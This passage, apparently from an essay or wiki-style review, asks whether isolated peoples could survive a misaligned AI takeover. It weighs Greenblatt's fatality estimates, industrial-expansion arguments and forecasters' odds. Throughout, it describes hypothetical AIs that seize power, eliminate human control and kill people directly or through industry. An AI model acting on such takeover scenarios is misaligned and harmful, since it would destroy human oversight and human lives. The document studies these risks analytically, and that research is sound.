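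Each factor has to be conditional on the ones before it, and an attacker that makes one of them low is likely to make the others low too. A disease that spreads unnoticed for two years suggests a careful planner, who would probably also have considered who would be left. Multiplying separate best guesses for m, u and k can therefore give a misleading answer, and considering each kind of attacker separately is safer. After an accident, or an attack by an AI with a limited aim, u is close to 100 percent, and some unreached group seems likely to survive unless the disease persists. If an AI aims at extinction and can operate without people, both m and u might be low, and 36,000 people in known forests, valleys and islands would be a small obstacle compared with the 8 billion it had already attacked.

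## An AI that keeps power: does being cut off still help

A group that escapes a single attack has to survive its aftermath. If a misaligned AI, meaning one that works against its developers' intentions, took power and kept it, the group would also have to live with what the AI did to the planet over the following centuries. Beckstead thought in 2015 that refuges would be of little use in that case. He classed runaway AI with alien invasion as "overkill" scenarios, because such hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He covered this in two sentences and did not explain how an AI would find people in a forest.

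Later writers have supplied the missing reasoning. Some argue that an AI in control could take as long as it liked to find survivors. Others argue that it would not need to look for them, because its industry would ruin their land.

### Control first, killing later

RAND's team had looked for a single catastrophe that could kill everyone. In its reply, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that an AI could win control first and cause extinction later, "by any means and over any timespan". It said that conquerors rarely kill all the inhabitants of a territory, and instead show enough strength to end resistance. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender, about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that won control this way might not need robots, since it could steal money and hire people.

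Small yearly risks add up. If each year there is a chance h that something the AI does destroys a group or its land, the chance that the group lasts t years is (1 − h)^t. With a yearly risk of one in 1,000, a group has a 74 percent chance of lasting 300 years. At one in 200 the chance is 22 percent, and at one in 100 it is 5 percent. Having many groups would help less than it does against a disease, because a decision to mine the Amazon would affect most of them at once.

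One commenter replied that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had asked about extinction and losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. That reply misses the point about time, but the Observatory's argument does have a gap. The Observatory shows that an AI in control could kill the remaining survivors, but says little about whether it would want to.

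The Rotterdam example also fits isolated peoples poorly, because they would not surrender to anyone. They would survive only if the new ruler kept leaving them alone, as India has done with North Sentinel.

### Industry on every kind of land

AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* says that an AI might not bother to target remote people, "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization", but argues that they could die as a side effect of its industry. An AI with uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, and unlike the harm from a bomb or a disease, this expansion would not be limited by distance or immunity. The AI might cover the land with power plants and data centres, heat the planet with waste heat, cool it for more efficient computing, or take it apart for raw materials. People could survive almost none of these, however isolated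 they were.

How soon this would reach the forest depends on how fast industry can grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* includes further effects, such as cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and its central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

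A rough calculation shows how much land such rates would need. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If solar panels yield 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, supplying all of it would require about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. After four doublings, the panels would cover eight million square kilometres, nearly the area of the Sahara. After eight, they would cover 128 million, almost all of Earth's ice-free land. Eight doublings would take eight years at one doubling a year, and between three and five years at the faster rates.

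The calculation assumes that power use grows in step with output and that all the power comes from solar panels on land. Metal shortages could slow the growth, and much of the industry could move to the oceans or into space. Nuclear power would spare the land but add heat. If panels did spread over the land, the cloudy Amazon would probably last longer than the Sahara, which has some of the best land in the world for solar power and whose people tournament forecasters cited as likely survivors.

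An industry can also starve people without touching the places where the most isolated live. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which this happens although nobody intends to kill humanity. Robots become the main producers and consumers, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and machines tolerate pollution that is toxic to people. Most of the remaining humans starve within a few years of the world's farms closing. The story is an illustration and its dates are early, with robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030. People who never bought food would escape the famine, though they could still lose their forest to the panels or their rivers to the pollution. The paper defines omnicide as the death of "all or almost all" humans, so the event would still count as omnicide if a few forest peoples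 survived.

In the forum discussion *hestia's shortform*, hestia found it much easier to imagine an AI killing five billion people than killing everyone "down to the uncontacted tribes". One reply compared the last humans to species that have died out through climate change, which nobody caused in order to kill them. According to another, the tribes might last a few hundred years, but civilization would not come back.

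### Greenblatt's estimate

The most detailed estimate is Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2025 and described as speculative and low-effort. Greenblatt counts a takeover only when misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, not when they buy it from people in deals they mostly honour. If a takeover happens, Greenblatt expects about half of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of extinction at around 25 percent.

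Extinction here means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Greenblatt imagines most people dying in the first few years and the last ones possibly much later. People who agree to have their minds copied into computers do not count as dead, but people whom an AI alters beyond recognition against their will do. The time limit matters for isolated peoples. If a forest people died out 350 years after the takeover, humanity would have survived by Greenblatt's definition but not by the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people.

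The estimate has three parts, and industrial expansion is the largest. Greenblatt thinks that AIs without any motive to keep people alive would kill everyone as a by-product of growth. But there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68 percent chance that industry does not kill a large share of humanity. Allowing for a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive lowers the 20 percent to about 15 and raises the result to 72 percent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the result a little more. That leaves a chance of around 25 percent that industry kills a large share of humanity, and Greenblatt puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15 percent. The notes contain no derivation of the 15 percent from the 25.

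An AI might also want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing them, perhaps because training had left it with odd preferences about humans. Greenblatt gives this a 4 percent chance of causing extinction. Finally, the takeover itself could kill people, since killing them might help the AI win or stay in power, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs might kill many more. If industry has not already caused extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

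| Cause of extinction | Greenblatt's estimate | Would being cut off help? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Hardly, because heat, pollution and construction can reach every region |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | Little, because the AI would look for them and have time to do so |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction | Yes, if the AI has no reason to pursue people who pose no threat |

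Let I, M and T stand for the three estimates in the table, from top to bottom. Then

P(extinction, given takeover) ≈ I + M + (1 − I)·T

which comes to 15 + 4 + 4.25, or about 23 percent, and Greenblatt rounds this to 25. Now suppose that people who are cut off would survive every takeover that would otherwise kill everyone. T falls to zero, and the total falls to 19 percent.

This is close to the most that isolation could do under Greenblatt's figures, and it may overstate the effect. In those figures, a takeover kills a quarter of humanity on average but kills everyone only 5 percent of the time, so some people usually survive. The 5 percent may already allow for people who are hard to reach, though Greenblatt does not mention them. If it does, subtracting it to account for isolation counts those people twice.

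The effect also depends on I, and estimates of it vary. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35 percent, and of the chance of something close to extinction to about 25 percent. A commenter on the Redwood Research page gave at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care about people even a little. If that chance is 15 percent instead of Greenblatt's 85, the chance that industry kills most people is 88 percent. If the ratio of killing everyone to killing most people stays at Greenblatt's 15 to 25, the chance that industry kills everyone is 53 percent. The table also includes a case in which industry is harmless because the AI either doesn't expand or expands away from Earth.

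| Assumption about industry | I | Extinction, given takeover | If cut-off people survive every takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to people | 0% | 9% | 4% |
| Greenblatt's original estimate | 15% | 23% | 19% |
| Greenblatt's later comment | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| The pessimistic commenter | 53% | 59% | 57% |

Being cut off can more than halve the risk if industry is harmless, but it hardly matters if industry is likely to kill everyone. Greenblatt's change of mind about industry moved the total by nearly ten percentage points, more than twice as much as being cut off could.

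These figures are all conditional on a takeover, so the effect on the overall risk is even smaller. One researcher who mostly agrees with Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. Combining that with Greenblatt's original estimate gives an 8.1 percent chance of extinction, or 6.7 percent if people who are cut off survive every takeover.

### Whether an AI would care enough

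Most of the disagreement about I is over how much it would help people if the AI cared about them a little. An AI that controlled a planet's industry would need only a small share of it to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay matters to an AI that wants to settle other galaxies, because some of them move out of reach as the universe expands, but Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually obtain.

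An AI might accept that loss for its own reasons or because somebody rewarded it. In later comments, Greenblatt gives a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough on their own, and a 75 percent chance that trade would give them a reason to. The trading partners could be aliens whom the AI expects to meet, or beings it can never contact. Philosophers call the second kind acausal trade, in which each side does its part because it predicts that the other will too. The 75 percent assumes that the AI takes such trade seriously and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two chances were independent, at least one motive would be present 84 percent of the time, close to the original 85. But Greenblatt accepts that they are linked, since evidence that minds seldom care about strangers would lower both.

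The main objection is that an AI that slightly prefers a world with people in it might always prefer to use the resources for something else. A commenter imagined that an AI would have to give up one galaxy to preserve the Earth. That may be a billionth of what it could have, but it is still a hundred billion stars. The commenter compared this to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than filling one percent of the pantry with apples. Greenblatt replied that the estimate concerns a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources however rich one becomes, which is different from a slight preference. People show this willingness when they would refuse to kill the inhabitants of another planet for a modest gain. The commenter thought that such a trait was natural in humans and unlikely in an advanced AI. Nobody has evidence about how a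 system that powerful would weigh such things, so the 85 percent estimate is only as reliable as the analogy with people.

Even a willing AI might fail to act. Greenblatt lists three ways this could happen:

- the AI might be so impatient that a month's delay costs it a great deal;
- several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause;
- saving people might be so low a priority that the AI never gets round to it.

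Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities that need few resources. Brazil's slow progress in confirming reports of isolated groups is an example.

An AI that wanted some humans to survive might still not protect people who are cut off. It could gather humans into shelters and then boil the oceans, and Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for the AI would be the time it took to round people up. The people hardest to find would add most to the delay, so an AI that cared only slightly might leave them out, and being out of reach would then be a disadvantage. Peoples who have avoided outsiders for a century would also face the contact they fear if they were moved to a shelter, with the same risk of disease.

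Isolated people could stay where they are only if the AI left the Earth largely intact. Greenblatt expects that to delay the AI's expansion by less than three years, and probably by less than one. This would be a very small loss for a patient AI, but a larger one than providing shelters. An AI that counted whales and chimpanzees as equal to people might leave the Earth intact anyway, though a commenter pointed out that caring about every animal would make protection take far more resources. Copying people's minds into computers would take the least, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources, but a forest people could hardly give informed consent to it.

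Finally, the AI would have to keep caring about people. In the discussion that hestia started, one participant found it believable that an AI would care a little about people for a few human generations, but doubted that any weak motive would stay stable for longer.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt's average of 50 percent deaths includes many outcomes in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest lives on. In 2026 another forecaster replied that such outcomes are improbable, and gave these odds, which are not conditional on a takeover:

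| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills more than 1 percent but fewer than 99 percent | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent | 63% |

The forecaster expected a takeover to kill 89 percent of humanity on average. That figure follows if the top two rows are the takeover outcomes and about half of humanity dies in the middle row. On that reading, 78 percent of takeovers end in extinction or a human zoo, about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction alone.

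One reason is that people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, so the AI would either lose or have to exterminate them. Another is that defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. The forecaster also compared takeovers to airliner accidents, which mostly kill nobody or everybody because few combinations of speed and angle kill half the passengers. Present-day AIs that defy people also often behave erratically, so an AI might destroy humanity even if doing so greatly harmed the AI itself.

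These arguments give good reason to doubt that billions of people would survive alongside a hostile AI, but they are weaker for people who are cut off. A village without electricity could not mount a desperate resistance. The airliner comparison assumes that everyone is on the same aircraft, and isolated people are not. An AI that behaves erratically might endanger them, but it might also lack the persistence to search every island. The argument that does apply to remote groups is that machines can tolerate a much wider range of climates than people can, so the danger to these groups again comes from industry.

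Other writers expect most people, or at least the species, to survive. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought billions of deaths in a takeover were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". One philosopher, commenting on disempowerment, put the chance that humanity would still exist after 2100 above 50 percent, and perhaps at 80 percent or more. The reasoning is close to Greenblatt's. Current civilization uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so humanity could survive if a small minority of AIs had some reason to keep people, such as nostalgia, past promises or an interest in experiments. An 80 percent chance of survival implies a 20 percent chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's 25 percent, although it covers a much shorter period.

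### Extinction and disempowerment

Even those who are optimistic about survival generally expect disempowerment, in which humans are alive but no longer decide what happens to them or to the world. An isolated people might notice little difference at first, since outside governments already decide whether loggers may enter its forest. But if the AI tolerated people only while they posed no threat, nobody could rebuild an industrial society, and the long recovery that Hanson and Matheny hoped for could not happen. Someone who values survivors mainly for the civilizations they might found would therefore consider this outcome nearly as bad as extinction.

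Many 2026 estimates of AI risk combine extinction with other outcomes. According to Axios, people use p(doom), the usual shorthand for a guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, to mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Its list of estimates includes a 99.99 percent p(doom) from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a 10 to 25 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither number separates out the risk of extinction.

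A February 2026 survey of 59 people who work on these risks has the same difficulty, because it combined two outcomes that some people regard as very different. It asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 percent and called disempowerment a significant risk that might not make the future bad. In a smaller online poll from around the start of 2026, about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

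If the survey's median of 25 percent consists entirely of AI takeovers, Greenblatt's original figure for extinction after a takeover implies a 6 percent chance of extinction. The 78 percent implied by the reply to Greenblatt raises that to as much as 20 percent, though some of this is really the human zoo. People who are cut off can change only the part that is extinction. If they survived every takeover that would otherwise kill everyone, the chance of extinction under Greenblatt's original figure would fall from about 6 percent to just under 5, and the survey's 25 percent would stay the same.
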